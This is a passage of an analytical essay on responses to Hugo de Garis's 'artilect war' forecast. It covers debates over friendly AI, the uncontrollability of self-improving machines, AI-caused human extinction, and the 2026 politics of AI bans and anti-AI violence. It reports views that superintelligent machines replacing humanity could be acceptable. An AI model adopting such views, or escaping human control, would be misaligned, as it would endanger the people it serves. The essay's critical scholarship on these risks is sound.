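Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, wrote mainly about Moravec and Kurzweil in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and he placed de Garis's book among the supporting texts of the movement they led. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the book's thesis that these writers borrowed their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. In this account, they divide the world into mind and body, or machine and biology. They feel alienated by slow learning and mortal bodies, and they expect a glorious world of computation in which AIs live alongside people who have uploaded their minds. Geraci also finds a counterpart to Christ's thousand-year reign in the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before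 it ends biological life.

Parts of Geraci's reading fit de Garis very well. De Garis calls artilects gods and Cosmism a religion for scientists, and he sorts humanity into two camps for a last battle. Geraci's reading may explain why a forecast with so little evidence was so easy to remember and retell.

Other parts of de Garis's scenario fit the apocalyptic pattern badly. The faithful in a biblical apocalypse can take comfort that God has already decided who will win, but de Garis does not know who would win, and if the Cosmists did, the gods they built might exterminate them too. In Geraci's account, uploading is the route to salvation, but de Garis associates it with the Cyborgists, whom he expects Terrans to treat as enemies.

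Geraci's parallels with scripture also cannot show whether the forecast is true. People described nuclear war in the language of Revelation too, and the missiles were real. The parallels do not test whether millions of people would kill over artilects, which is a question about political behaviour.

### The break with the Singularity Institute

De Garis criticised the transhumanist movement in an essay for H+ Magazine in August 2012. He mainly targeted the Singularity Institute, which hoped to develop "friendly" AI, a machine that would stay friendly to humans however often it modified itself. *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), published on the technology blog 33rd Square, summarised and answered his five arguments. It agreed that friendly AI would be difficult to develop but rejected his claim that the work was pointless.

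De Garis called his opening argument "The Tail Wagging The Dog". He found the institute's hope "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible", because it assumed that humans could anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them. The institute's proposal was subtler. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine that wanted good things for people would have no reason to make itself stop wanting them, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Its designers would have to get the original goals right, but not foresee every later thought. Nobody knew how to get the goals right, so de Garis had good grounds for doubt, but a gap in intelligence does not by itself prove the project impossible.

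De Garis's argument from "unpredictable complexity" was better. He expected artilects to be huge neural networks modelled on the brain, too complex for anyone to understand. He argued that engineers could find out what such a machine would do only by running it, and would learn too late if it was unfriendly. He guessed well about the networks, since developers of the leading AI systems of the 2020s do train large neural networks and learn much of what they can do by running them. His claim that engineers would learn too late is harder to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. If machines improve slowly, as the artilect war requires, engineers can run many versions that are too weak to do much harm. Good behaviour in a weak machine does not guarantee it in a strong one, but these tests would give engineers more evidence than de Garis allowed for.

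De Garis also argued that engineers would inevitably use evolution to design AI, and that evolved machines are unpredictable by nature. He had built his own networks this way, and Goertzel had doubted in about 2001 that the method would extend to a complete mind. The concern applies to any method, evolutionary or not, in which engineers select a machine for its results without knowing how it produces them.

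The fourth argument was de Garis's fear that cosmic rays would damage the molecule-sized circuits of a friendly artilect and leave it with mutated goals. 33rd Square treated this as a continuation of his other worries, but it seems the weakest of the five. Engineers already protect spacecraft computers from radiation with duplicate components and error-correcting codes, and an artilect that wanted to keep its goals could protect itself the same way. A random fault is also much more likely to break a program than to give it a coherent new purpose.

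33rd Square singled out the "Terran Politician Rejection" argument. De Garis wrote that funding the Singularity Institute was pointless because Terran politicians would outlaw artilects before anyone could build them, whatever the institute told the politicians. 33rd Square replied that this was like saying nobody will ever clone a human because the law forbids it, when someone with the ability and the will would go ahead anyway.

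33rd Square's cloning example has aged badly, since nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. But few people have much to gain from cloning a person, while companies and armies have a great deal to gain from intelligent machines, so a ban on artilects would be harder to enforce. De Garis did not expect one to hold. In his forecast, Cosmists defy the Terrans, in one version by building artilects in secret. He could not use a ban to dismiss the institute and still predict the war with the same confidence, because if the ban worked, the Terrans would have no artilects to fear and much less reason to fight. If it failed, someone would build artilects, and it would matter a great deal whether anybody had worked out how to make them friendly.

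33rd Square concluded that friendly AI might well be impossible, but that moving towards artilects without trying for something like the "Three Laws", the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people, was foolish. The institute had itself campaigned against relying on those laws. Still, 33rd Square's argument answers de Garis on funding, because a small chance of success can justify work on friendly AI when the alternative is extinction.

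De Garis (2012) complained that transhumanists in general thought too small, in a part of the essay titled "Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned". His example was a cubic millimetre of sand, which he said had a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the computing capacity of the brain. The arithmetic is about right. A grain of quartz that size contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, and if each switched every femtosecond, they would process 8 × 10³⁴ bits a second, or 8 × 10¹⁸ times his figure for the brain. But sand has this capacity only if engineers can make every atom in it compute. The figure is closer to an upper limit on what they might build than to a forecast of what people will put in their heads, and it gives no indication of how quickly engineers would reach that limit.

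Goertzel, once the institute's director of research, had argued with it two years earlier from the opposite side. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he set out its case that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and end up with no regard for human values. He accepted the logic but rejected the premises. He and de Garis both still wanted the machines built, although Goertzel thought a proof of friendliness was unnecessary and de Garis thought it was unattainable.

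### Who would start it?

The IEET had begun publishing arguments about the war before the August essay. Prisco was confident that Cosmists would not start it. He thought education and civilisation were making people gentler, and pointed to their increasingly kind treatment of animals. In his happier version of the future, the Cosmists leave for the stars, and an embassy stays behind to help any Terrans who want to follow.

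Benjamin Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, objected that Prisco was writing at a time when the meat industry was larger than ever before. People in rich countries seldom butcher animals themselves because slaughterhouse workers do it for them. Abbott thought violence between humans had followed the same pattern, declining among the general population while intensifying in particular places. This undermines Prisco's evidence and also bears on the fear behind the Terran case. If humans are the example of how a more intelligent species treats a less intelligent one, their treatment of pets is reassuring only if we ignore their treatment of pigs.

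Another problem with Prisco's confidence is that he vouches for the Cosmists, when in de Garis's forecast the Terrans strike first. The Cosmists' gentleness would prevent that only if the Terrans trusted them. Emigration might not satisfy the Terrans either, since in the version de Garis gave *Wired* in 1997 they follow the Cosmists into space. Prisco was also thinking of Cosmists like himself, who want to spread compassion through the universe, whereas de Garis's Cosmists include anyone willing to risk extinction.

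Abbott had considered the same settlement in the stars, partly as an idea for science fiction, and sympathised with Prisco's pluralism, but they disagreed about whom people should fear. Prisco had ended with recent violence against scientists, which he treated as the start of a Terran resistance, and linked to an article headed "Anarchists attack science". *Nature* had used that headline in May 2012 for a report on attacks that included one in which gunmen shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company, in the leg. The shooting resembles the assassinations of company heads that begin de Garis's war, but the gunmen's grievance was nuclear power. Abbott worried that Prisco's account would encourage a crackdown on anarchists while ignoring the harm that states and corporations do with technology. Abbott wrote that the last few centuries gave people "plenty to fear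 from proponents of progress". On that point Abbott was closer to de Garis, whose Cosmists would accept a billion deaths, than to Prisco.

The IEET continued to give de Garis a platform after his essay. In July 2014 it ran an interview by Adam Ford titled *Artificial Intelligence - We Had Better Start Thinking About it Now!* The accompanying biography gave de Garis's age as 64, but he was 66 by then, so the biography, at least, was about two years old. Three months later the institute published a piece that directly tried to talk people out of the war.

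Kris Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, began by pointing out that nobody was close to producing consciousness on a computer or even had a full theory of how humans experience it. This matters less than Notaro supposed, because Terrans fear what artilects might do, and a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. The state of the science in 2014 is also weak evidence against a war that de Garis placed late in the century.

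Notaro's better argument was that people get used to altering their brains. Many already do so with caffeine, antidepressants and mood stabilisers, and most might come to regard gene therapy for intelligence, or a wireless link between brain and computer, as equally normal. This is another reason to doubt that Terrans could agree on a line between humans and cyborgs, but it does not apply to artilects that companies build from scratch. On those, Notaro stated only a belief that a singularity would produce compassionate intelligence, and left the argument for another article.

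Notaro told transhumanists not to start a war, but asked more of their opponents, who were to embrace technological change. The article identifies these opponents mainly as primitivists and religious fundamentalists, though de Garis's Terrans need not be religious to fear artilects. Notaro also wanted everyone to work together on housing, health care and putting Fox News out of business. "Transhumanism and posthumanism is inevitable, but a Gigadeath war is not", Notaro wrote. A Terran who believed the first part might conclude that talking was useless.

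### Mainstream by 2014?

De Garis gave a ninety-minute interview to Singularity Weblog in June 2012. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reported that de Garis was technical consultant on a major Hollywood film about species dominance, due in 2013, and that Steven Spielberg was making *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising. Because of these films, de Garis believed that species dominance should be a mainstream issue by 2014.

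Spielberg postponed his film *Robopocalypse* indefinitely in January 2013, and it was still unreleased a decade later. The closest thing to an artilect war in cinemas was *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, in which anti-technology extremists assassinate AI researchers. It did poorly at the box office, but Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used its release to publish a newspaper article warning that people were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

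That summer Bostrom, whom Gumbs had filmed alongside de Garis, published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By October Notaro was referring to "all the talk recently" about AI as the greatest existential risk. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett still thought the singularity had the earmarks of an urban legend, but he named Musk and Hawking among its "illustrious converts". Looking back in 2016, Goertzel also saw the change in research funding. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for about half a billion dollars, and Musk and others had pledged a billion to OpenAI.

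De Garis was roughly right about when the public would start to hear about dangerous AI, though well-known scientists and businessmen did more than Hollywood to draw attention to it. He was wrong to expect the debate to be about species dominance. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom were mostly asking how to keep advanced machines safe, a problem de Garis had told the Singularity Institute it was pointless to work on. Major political parties were not yet divided anywhere over whether humanity should build such machines at all, and no one was organising as a Terran or a Cosmist.

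## How he has been cited and debated since 2015

By 2015 academic researchers were surveying the arguments about dangerous AI. Some cited de Garis, usually for a single claim and without examining it. Goertzel, who had first doubted that the war would happen in about 2001, was still debating him in 2026.

### De Garis in an academic survey

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for stopping AGI from doing harm on a global scale and has more than 300 references. It cites de Garis on several points, including the artilect war. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose hopes de Garis had called contemptible when it had a different name. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

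Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the war in one sentence, saying that de Garis expects disagreement over building AGI to end in open warfare. They don't discuss how likely this is. The sentence is in a section on outlawing AGI, next to an argument by the bioethicist George Annas and colleagues that genetic engineering would lead to war between unmodified humans and "posthumans". Annas and colleagues concluded that governments should ban human cloning and inheritable modifications. Sotala and Yampolskiy remark that anyone who accepts this reasoning could also apply it to AGI.

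The pairing gives a misleading impression of de Garis. Annas wanted a ban to prevent a war, but de Garis predicted that an attempt to stop the Cosmists would start one. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves reject a ban as unworkable because they know of no general-purpose technology that humanity has permanently given up.

They trace the idea of giving up such machines to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against them. De Garis's Terrans instead fight the people who want to build the machines.

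Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite de Garis, along with three other writers, for the point that if some countries limit AGI research, others may speed theirs up, since the first to succeed could gain an immense economic and military advantage. One of the three, James Miller, suggested that this arms race could cause a nuclear war before anyone had built an AGI. A losing country might decide that coming second was worse than the retaliation for a first strike, even if the retaliation killed most of its people. Miller thought every country would want to avoid this, but that most would break a treaty against AGI research because it would be so easy to do in secret.

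This scenario is a more plausible route to billions of deaths than de Garis's, because it needs only existing weapons and states. It resembles one raised in 2010 by a LessWrong reader, who asked what an Israeli prime minister would do about an Iranian project. One weakness is that the losing government would have to be very confident both that its rival was about to succeed and that success would be decisive, and secrecy would make it hard to know how close the rival was.

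The survey also includes de Garis's argument that merging with machines is pointless because the electronic part of a hybrid would dwarf the biological part and leave something hardly different from a pure AGI. Kurzweil, his opponent in the BBC film, had similarly argued that connecting brains to computers would let people keep up for only a couple of extra decades.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that whether cyborgs keep human values depends on how engineers extend the brain. An extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and integrated with it gradually might leave a person roughly human, with the same values. Connecting the brain to programs that work very differently might not. This is one of the few substantive replies to de Garis in the academic literature. It also creates a problem for his politics, because if some cyborgs keep human values and others lose them, Terrans cannot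 tell friends from enemies by how much hardware people carry.

The survey's least flattering use of de Garis is under the heading "Let them kill us". Sotala and Yampolskiy report his suggestion that humanity's destruction might not matter, since our galaxy alone has hundreds of billions of stars, and that more intelligent machines would be better replacements. They object that this equates intelligence with value. Following Bostrom, they point out that a highly intelligent civilisation might not be conscious and might have no use for humour, love or friendship. Bostrom also argued that an artificial mind could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including one people would consider worthless.

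This is a strong objection to Cosmism, and de Garis's figures for computing speed don't refute it, because a machine 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain could use all that speed for something pointless. But the survey presents only half of what de Garis thought. He made the Cosmist case and eventually chose that side, yet he was horrified that people might remember him as the father of gigadeath. The New York Times Magazine had left the same impression in 1999 by quoting only his enthusiasm.

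### The wrong two sides

Six years later, Yampolskiy (2021) cited de Garis again in *AI Risk Skepticism*, which classified the reasons people give for dismissing the dangers of AI. He wrote that sceptics and advocates of AI safety were so far only debating, but that some had predicted a "species dominance debate" that would end in a global war, and he cited *The Artilect War* for this. He added that such a war could count as another risk of progress in AI, but did not discuss it further.

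The citation misidentifies the two sides. Yampolskiy's sceptics think advanced AI is far away, impossible or easy to control. Cosmists think it is possible and may exterminate humanity, but want to build it anyway. Their view is closer to "Let the Smarter Beings Win", which Yampolskiy himself lists among the objections to working on AI risk. The difference affects the forecast because more evidence could settle a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, but not one between people who agree about the danger and disagree about whether human survival matters most.

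Yampolskiy also passes on advice from research into introducing the public to AI risk. Speakers should refer to credible people such as Hawking, usually avoid science fiction, and not present "overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios". De Garis had built his publicity on such a scenario. That may help explain why people who shared his worry about uncontrollable machines rarely opened with his predicted war, although they also had reason to doubt the prediction itself.

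### Cosmists under another name

Critics of Silicon Valley have written about people whose views are close to Cosmism. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes three positions on human extinction and asks what each implies if a superintelligence causes it. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through violent deaths. On a further-loss view, it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards. On a pro-extinctionist view, a world without humans would be better.

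De Garis's Cosmists do not quite belong in the third group. They accept a risk of extinction in order to build artilects, but many would presumably be glad if humanity survived. The remark that Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to de Garis, that it would be better if machines replaced us, does belong there. De Garis's label covers both views, though someone can accept the risk without thinking that replacement would be better.

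Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* makes a similar distinction between open and less obvious forms of pro-extinctionism. It estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists, who want all sentient life to end because life involves suffering. It argues that a less obvious form has become immensely influential through transhumanism and other ideologies popular in Silicon Valley.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* distinguishes two ways of replacing our species: uploading people to computers, and building autonomous AIs that were never human. It rejects the first, arguing that a self cannot be duplicated. If someone made two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead, which is impossible. Even if this argument works against copying a mind, it is less effective against de Garis's Cyborgists, who want to add components to their own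 brains, which requires no copying.

The essay calls the second option "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. If that is right, it supports de Garis better than his lecture-hall votes did, because it concerns people with the money and skill to build the machines. It would also mean he was right to expect Cosmists among engineers and in industry. But popularity in an industry is hard to measure, and people who would welcome a successor species are not necessarily willing to kill for one. The essay's hostility to these people also does not make its readers Terrans in the violent sense.

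### Goertzel and de Garis, again

De Garis and Goertzel discussed AGI and the singularity in 2025, and in 2026 they debated the artilect war at Future Day, an annual event for discussing the future. Adam Ford moderated. The IEET had published his interview with de Garis in 2014. According to the event's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Ben Goertzel responds*, the question was whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species.

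These are separate questions, and the second assumes that humans will survive to rank second. De Garis had never been sure of that. Ranking second does not guarantee survival, since chimpanzees, which arguably hold that place now, are endangered.

The description also raises the question of whether people who cannot beat the machines might join them, perhaps in a "Jupiter brain quectotech utility fog". A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet, and a utility fog is a swarm of tiny robots that can take any shape. "Quecto" means 10⁻³⁰, so quectotech would be engineering at about a million-billionth of the width of a proton, a scale at which physicists know of nothing to build with. The suggestion is playful, but Goertzel had hoped in his 2010 manifesto that people would join the machines, and de Garis had never accepted that as a solution.

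De Garis spoke first, for about 21 minutes. Goertzel answered for 14, and the two then talked with each other for another 11. Ford then asked what would motivate an AI to behave morally. De Garis spoke briefly about what happens when AI becomes extremely powerful, and Goertzel spent more than nine minutes on whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate. They then discussed current systems, under the heading "narrow-AGIs", and whether to pursue full AGI by engineering it, copying the brain, or combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

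In about 2001, Goertzel's doubts concerned what people go to war over. By 2026 he and de Garis were spending much of their time on the character of the machines, a subject Goertzel had since argued about with the Singularity Institute. Their earlier disagreement still matters. If superintelligence turned out to be compassionate, Terrans would have feared it for nothing, but they have to decide whether to fight before anyone can find out. A good argument that it will be compassionate helps to prevent the war only if frightened people accept it in advance. De Garis has long argued that nobody can predict the behaviour of such complex machines, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident either way.

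Both men could also now discuss working systems that had impressed de Garis. In a ninety-minute interview that June, he was treating current AI almost as an intellectual companion, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026). The title asks whether humans are like a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do. The description ends with links to Yampolskiy's research papers and books, which suggests that he was the interviewer.

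De Garis had kept much of his forecast. He still spoke of minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours, the figure he had used in 2008, and still described a conflict between Cosmists and Terrans. He expected computing to move beyond nanotechnology to femtotechnology, which would use structures about the size of an atomic nucleus. He remained torn, admiring what the machines might become but recognising the danger to humanity. The description says that whether to build artilects "may" become the defining problem of the century, which is more cautious than the 2008 paper's abstract, where de Garis claimed that the question "will" dominate global politics.

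The interview also covered recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. De Garis doubted that humanity could guarantee lasting control over machines that improve this way. Many safety researchers would agree, but rapid self-improvement is hard to reconcile with the war he predicts, because his Terrans need years to organise and faster improvement would leave them less time.

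### Two old predictions and the politics of 2026

Goertzel predicted in his early profile, *Hugo de Garis*, that there would be a long public argument over AI, mixed up with more familiar conflicts. The LessWrong commenter who called the war silly in 2010 expected green activism, protests and demands to tax people who got rich from technology. Neither was thinking of the particular disputes of 2026, so matching them to the predictions is a matter of interpretation.

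On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. The count is CNBC's, reported by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

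This fits Goertzel's prediction closely, and the commenter's green movement fairly well. The mixture matters because a town that objects to its electricity bill may accept a data centre that pays for its own power, but no such offer would satisfy a Terran who fears extinction. De Garis could answer that a movement formed over water and electricity would give Terrans ready allies, but those allies might well stop campaigning once they had won on those issues.

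The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to what de Garis had in mind. Reason reported that November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

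De Garis deserves some credit for predicting in 2012 that politicians would try to outlaw artilects, as these two were doing. Goertzel's prediction held up less well. In an article from the same year, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, he and a co-author argued that speculative, long-term risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate AGI, because it was too hard to define and too profitable. They allowed that this might change after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, and the chatbots of the 2020s arguably did change it. AGI is still hard to define, and the bill's list of precursor traits is an attempt to solve that problem.

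The bill is still far from a Terran movement. Its sponsors were using ordinary congressional procedures, and Sanders had also opposed the power of large technology companies on economic grounds. In October 2025 he proposed a "robot tax" on big companies that replace workers with machines, which is close to what the LessWrong commenter had predicted.

The commenter argued less successfully that Luddites had never had much power and were not usually warlike. Opponents of data centres won nearly every vote that November, and a few opponents of AI had already turned to violence. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI head Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he had written against AI and the executives building it. A few days earlier, someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left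 a note reading "No data centers". The original Luddites, best known for smashing textile machinery, also shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812.

De Garis expects attacks on company heads early in the conflict, so the attack on Altman's home resembles the start of his scenario more closely than anything the press had reported in the 1990s. But he expects political parties to form first and then organise the violence. Prosecutors attributed the San Francisco attack to one man, and the note in Indianapolis was about a building.
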